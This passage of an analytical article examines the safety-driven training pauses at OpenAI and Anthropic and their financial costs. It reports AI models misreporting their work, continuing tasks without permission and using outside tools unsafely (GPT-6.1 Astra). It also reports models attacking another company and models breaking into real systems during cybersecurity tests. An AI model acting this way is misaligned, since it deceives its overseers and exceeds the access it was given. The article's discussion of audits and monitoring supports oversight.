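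OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company as saying that it made this decision "subsequently", so the wider pause may have begun a few days after the incident. OpenAI announced the wider pause on September 25 and resumed training on October 1, which means the pause lasted between six and eleven days.

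The company also said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident. That decision probably wasted much of the compute already used on that run, whereas the wider pause only postponed the other runs.

OpenAI used some of its chips for security work instead. After the July incident, it spent a "vast amount" of computing power on AI agents that searched its training systems for weaknesses, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still gave models limited access to the internet. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI has since trained its strongest models without live internet access.

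OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, presents such delays as a normal part of the company's work. It says OpenAI pauses training or holds back models when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. A model must now pass one safety review before OpenAI's employees can use it for practical work and another before the public can use it. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its intended use. The company acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

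### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. The model was not part of the September pause. It had done worse than its predecessor in alignment tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, continued tasks without asking permission, and used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

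OpenAI had made the new model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, which may have contributed to the problem. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a "trade-off" in anything concerning safety and alignment. A more persistent model can be more useful to customers but also more likely to exceed its instructions.

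OpenAI lost less from the cancellation than it would have from abandoning the whole model. It hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It had also released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so customers had a recent model. The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

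OpenAI may still have lost some sales. Anthropic launched its Sonnet 5.5 model on the day of the cancellation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. If OpenAI's revenue was about $50 billion a year, losing a twentieth of it for a month would have cost the company about $200 million. Chief executive Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. On that view, releasing it might have cost OpenAI money too.

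### Anthropic's postponed pretraining

Anthropic's delay is longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced on November 30, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. It wanted time to improve its alignment work and its protection of model weights, the learned numbers someone would need to steal to copy a model.

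Amodei said no specific incident led to the delay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He promised to extend it if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. He called six weeks "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus of October 26 that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft. The company had only postponed the start of training, although NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes this as a pause. The filing and Amodei's essay probably refer to the same delay, although the reported passage in the filing doesn't mention alignment. If so, Anthropic had decided on the delay at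 least five weeks before the essay.

The filing also described pauses that got less attention. A mistake during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner had left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet, and four models got into real computer systems. Anthropic suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. OpenAI's September pause also covered evaluations. A safety pause can therefore stop safety tests as well as capability research, at least until the company secures the tests.

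### Staff transfers and the 14-day rule

Over several months, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. It was moving more than 100 others when Amodei published the essay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

If "dozens" means about 50, the two groups come to roughly 150 people, or 3 percent of Anthropic's staff. At the company's average cost per employee in the third quarter, employing them costs about $190 million a year. Anthropic would have paid them anyway, so the transfer needs little new money. But the teams they left will get less done. Inference engineers, for example, help Anthropic serve more customers with the same chips.

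Anthropic's engineers are busy reviewing the company's pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments, replacing outside software with in-house software, and restricting the most sensitive models to tightly controlled computing clusters.

Amodei also announced a trial rule for any new model that advances the frontier. For 14 days after training the model, Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable. Staff can still use it for security and safety research during this time if the company has confirmed it is safe to use internally. Amodei sees the rule as a first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI develops better versions of itself without human involvement. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days after a large increase in capability.

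The rule doesn't leave chips idle, because researchers can carry on with an older model. Suppose Anthropic trains four such models a year. A 14-day wait would keep capability researchers from using the newest model for 56 days a year. A 90-day wait would do so for 360 days, leaving them nearly always one generation behind. The trial version would therefore slow research very little, but the legal version could slow it considerably if new models make researchers much more productive.

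### Redirecting chips that are already paid for

All of Anthropic's work draws on one pool of compute, so the company could use the postponed run's chips for safety research, other experiments or customers. Accounts of the essay don't cover what the company is doing with them.

Chips can't always be redirected from one job to another. Moving software between TPUs and Nvidia chips takes work, and a large training run needs thousands of closely linked chips, while many safety experiments and customer requests can run on small groups of them. Stricter security makes redirecting chips harder. Anthropic can't move a sensitive model to idle chips elsewhere if it must stay in a restricted cluster, and some of OpenAI's jobs had to wait for secure systems even though the company had already paid for the chips.

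Serving customers is the easiest alternative use for a postponed training run's chips while compute is scarce. If Anthropic used the chips to replace some of its expensive short-term compute, the delay would have saved cash. It might also have brought in revenue if customers wanted the extra capacity, since compute that serves customers earns several times its cost. The delay would have increased safety spending only if Anthropic used the chips for safety research or monitoring.

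A shortage of researchers also limits how many extra chips safety work can use. Safety work takes up an estimated 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute, so it would have to grow about 17-fold to use all of it. 150 transferred engineers could hardly manage that within six weeks.

Much of the work behind the delay, such as replacing outside software, controlling who can access the weights and checking training data, needs few chips and takes mostly staff time, although AI models can help. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced needs far more compute. Whether spare chips help with safety therefore depends on the problem a company is trying to solve.

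### Six weeks of idle capacity

Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $31 billion a year under the terms in its September draft prospectus. Six weeks of this comes to about $3.6 billion:

$31 billion × 6/52 = $3.6 billion

The higher minimums from November would raise the result to about $4 billion. Anthropic would waste the full $3.6 billion only if it paid at the average rate and left every chip under the three contracts unused for six weeks, so the sum is a ceiling on the cost of idle chips under those contracts. It excludes the Broadcom leases and the SpaceX rental.

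The actual waste was probably far smaller, because Anthropic still had customers to serve and other research to run. In the first half of 2026, it used about $1.4 billion of compute every six weeks for training, research and internal use combined. If the postponed run would have needed half of that, and Anthropic had no other use for half of those chips, it would have wasted about $340 million. The figure could be higher, because Anthropic's compute bill has grown since then, or close to zero if it found another use for every chip.

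Anthropic owes the contract payments whether or not it delays training, so the cost of the delay is mostly the revenue it loses because the next model arrives later. If that model would have brought in an additional $20 billion a year, a six-week delay would cost about $2.3 billion, even if no chip was ever idle. The loss would grow if a competitor released a better model first and kept the customers who switched.

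Some of that loss may never happen. Anthropic could make up time later in the project, and customers may keep buying its existing models. But when progress is faster, each lost week means more lost improvement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, stopping all progress for six weeks would forgo as much improvement as stopping for 12 weeks would have a year before. The postponement should have a smaller effect, since smaller research projects continued.

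### Warnings to investors

Anthropic warned in the prospectus that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a related warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

These warnings show that Anthropic's managers and lawyers considered the cost of a delay worth disclosing, but the reported passages give no figure for it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that companies going public commonly list many risks, including routine ones.

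The warnings may also make it slightly easier for Anthropic to delay a model, because an investor who loses money from a safety pause can't easily claim that the company hid the possibility. But the filing also gives managers a strong commercial reason to continue. According to Zvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models help develop better ones, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. The 14-day rule slows that process a little, and a 90-day rule for one company alone would put the plan at risk.

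David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while acknowledging that the AI's capability could outpace safety. Anthropic would face this conflict even if it rented every chip by the hour, but its compute contracts make it more expensive to resolve the conflict by slowing down.

### What the delays prove

Both companies changed their plans despite large fixed bills. OpenAI was spending far more than it earned and had missed several revenue targets, yet it paused important training runs and gave up a release. Anthropic postponed a major run on its own, nine months after withdrawing its written promise to pause. Both companies also made changes that will outlast the delays, such as OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's staff transfers.

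But all the training delays so far have been short. A company with a ten-year contract can easily leave some chips idle for two weeks, especially if it expects to catch up later. The delays are therefore little evidence of whether it could afford to leave them idle for a year.

OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to stop. Its models had attacked another company, Florida's attorney general was asking a court to restrict its new models, and US senators were taking an interest. Another incident during training could have led to lawsuits or an order to stop for much longer, so continuing as before might have cost OpenAI more than stopping.

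Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's, if Amodei is right that no incident caused it. But delaying was easier for Anthropic, because it had just raised tens of billions of dollars and had a strong product range. In late September, Zvi argued that OpenAI's cancellation left Anthropic so far ahead that it could hold back new Opus and Mythos models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

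Tech Trenches lists that release as part of a pattern. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and released Fable 5.2 alongside Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. In the blog's view, the products that earned money that quarter arrived on schedule, while the delay affected a training run that no outsider could see. It acknowledges as an exception that Anthropic is holding back some newer models until it can better detect misuse.

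A company can consistently sell finished models during a training delay, because the next model may carry risks that the current ones don't, and current sales help pay fixed costs while the company works on safety. But a delay that loses the company few sales is weak evidence about what it would do if safety required it to withdraw a product. Anthropic's earlier decision about its Mythos model is more informative. According to Amodei, the company held the model back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months.

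Outsiders can't easily check the dates of most of these delays. Anthropic never published its original November schedule, and it will itself decide when its safety work is good enough to begin training. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The 14-day rule isn't backed by a similar legal risk, and the blog found nothing in the essay about who would check that staff followed it.

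OpenAI also wouldn't say when its summer slowdown had begun or when it expected to return to its normal pace, according to a Guardian report summarized in The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company resumed training on October 1 but didn't disclose this until October 23.

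Developers could solve much of this problem by giving outside reviewers internal access. METR spent from mid-August to October 29 reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, though Anthropic redacted some of the most useful evidence from the published report. A similar review between November and January could confirm that pretraining had not started. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, also examined OpenAI's internal systems and found weaknesses, but had not verified the company's fixes by late October.

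Amodei wants evaluators to have almost the same access as employees. Zvi praises the idea but says the developers haven't fully provided that access, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Amodei writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, which suggests that investors weren't worried about a six-week delay. Anthropic also joined a major share index that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares, so the rise can't show that investors welcomed the delay. Still, employees with large shareholdings avoided the losses that a pause might have caused.

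### A delay of a year

A year without a stronger model would be a much harder test. Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion for compute and related services in the year to September 2027, and its staff cost about $2.6 billion a year apart from stock. After its share sale, it had roughly $237 billion in cash and short-term investments. The table leaves out tax, interest and other costs:

| Revenue over the year, $ billion | Shortfall, $ billion | Cash left, $ billion |
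|---|---|---|
| 68 (the third quarter's rate) | 5 | 232 |
| 45 (a third lower) | 28 | 209 |
| 34 (half) | 39 | 198 |

Anthropic could therefore survive the year, but it would be in danger afterwards. Its payments average up to $117 billion a year between late 2027 and 2030, and it expects to cover them with revenue of at least $190 billion in 2028. If revenue stayed at $45 billion and Anthropic had to pay the full amount, its remaining cash would run out in under three years. If it avoided every conditional or terminable payment, the yearly bill could fall to about $51 billion and the shortfall to $8 billion. A long delay would thus make Anthropic end commitments, such as the SpaceX rental, that it didn't need to end during a six-week delay.

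Redirecting capacity would also become less effective. Customers might want the extra capacity for a few months, but demand could weaken if rivals offered much better models. Anthropic would then have more chips than its safety researchers could use, and bills it had agreed to on the assumption of strong growth.

Amodei opposes a general halt partly because American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic alone stopped for a year, it could lose its lead over American rivals within months and over Chinese developers by the end of the pause. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Zvi sees no explanation of how the company would know it had reached that point.

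OpenAI has less room for a long delay. It has about $130 billion in cash and expects to use an average of $58 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, even if its revenue grows as planned. If a year without a stronger model left its 2027 revenue $20 billion below plan, OpenAI could use $78 billion, or 60 percent of its cash, in the year its payments to Oracle begin. It would probably need new money from investors or easier terms from its suppliers, neither of which it needed for its two-week delay in August.
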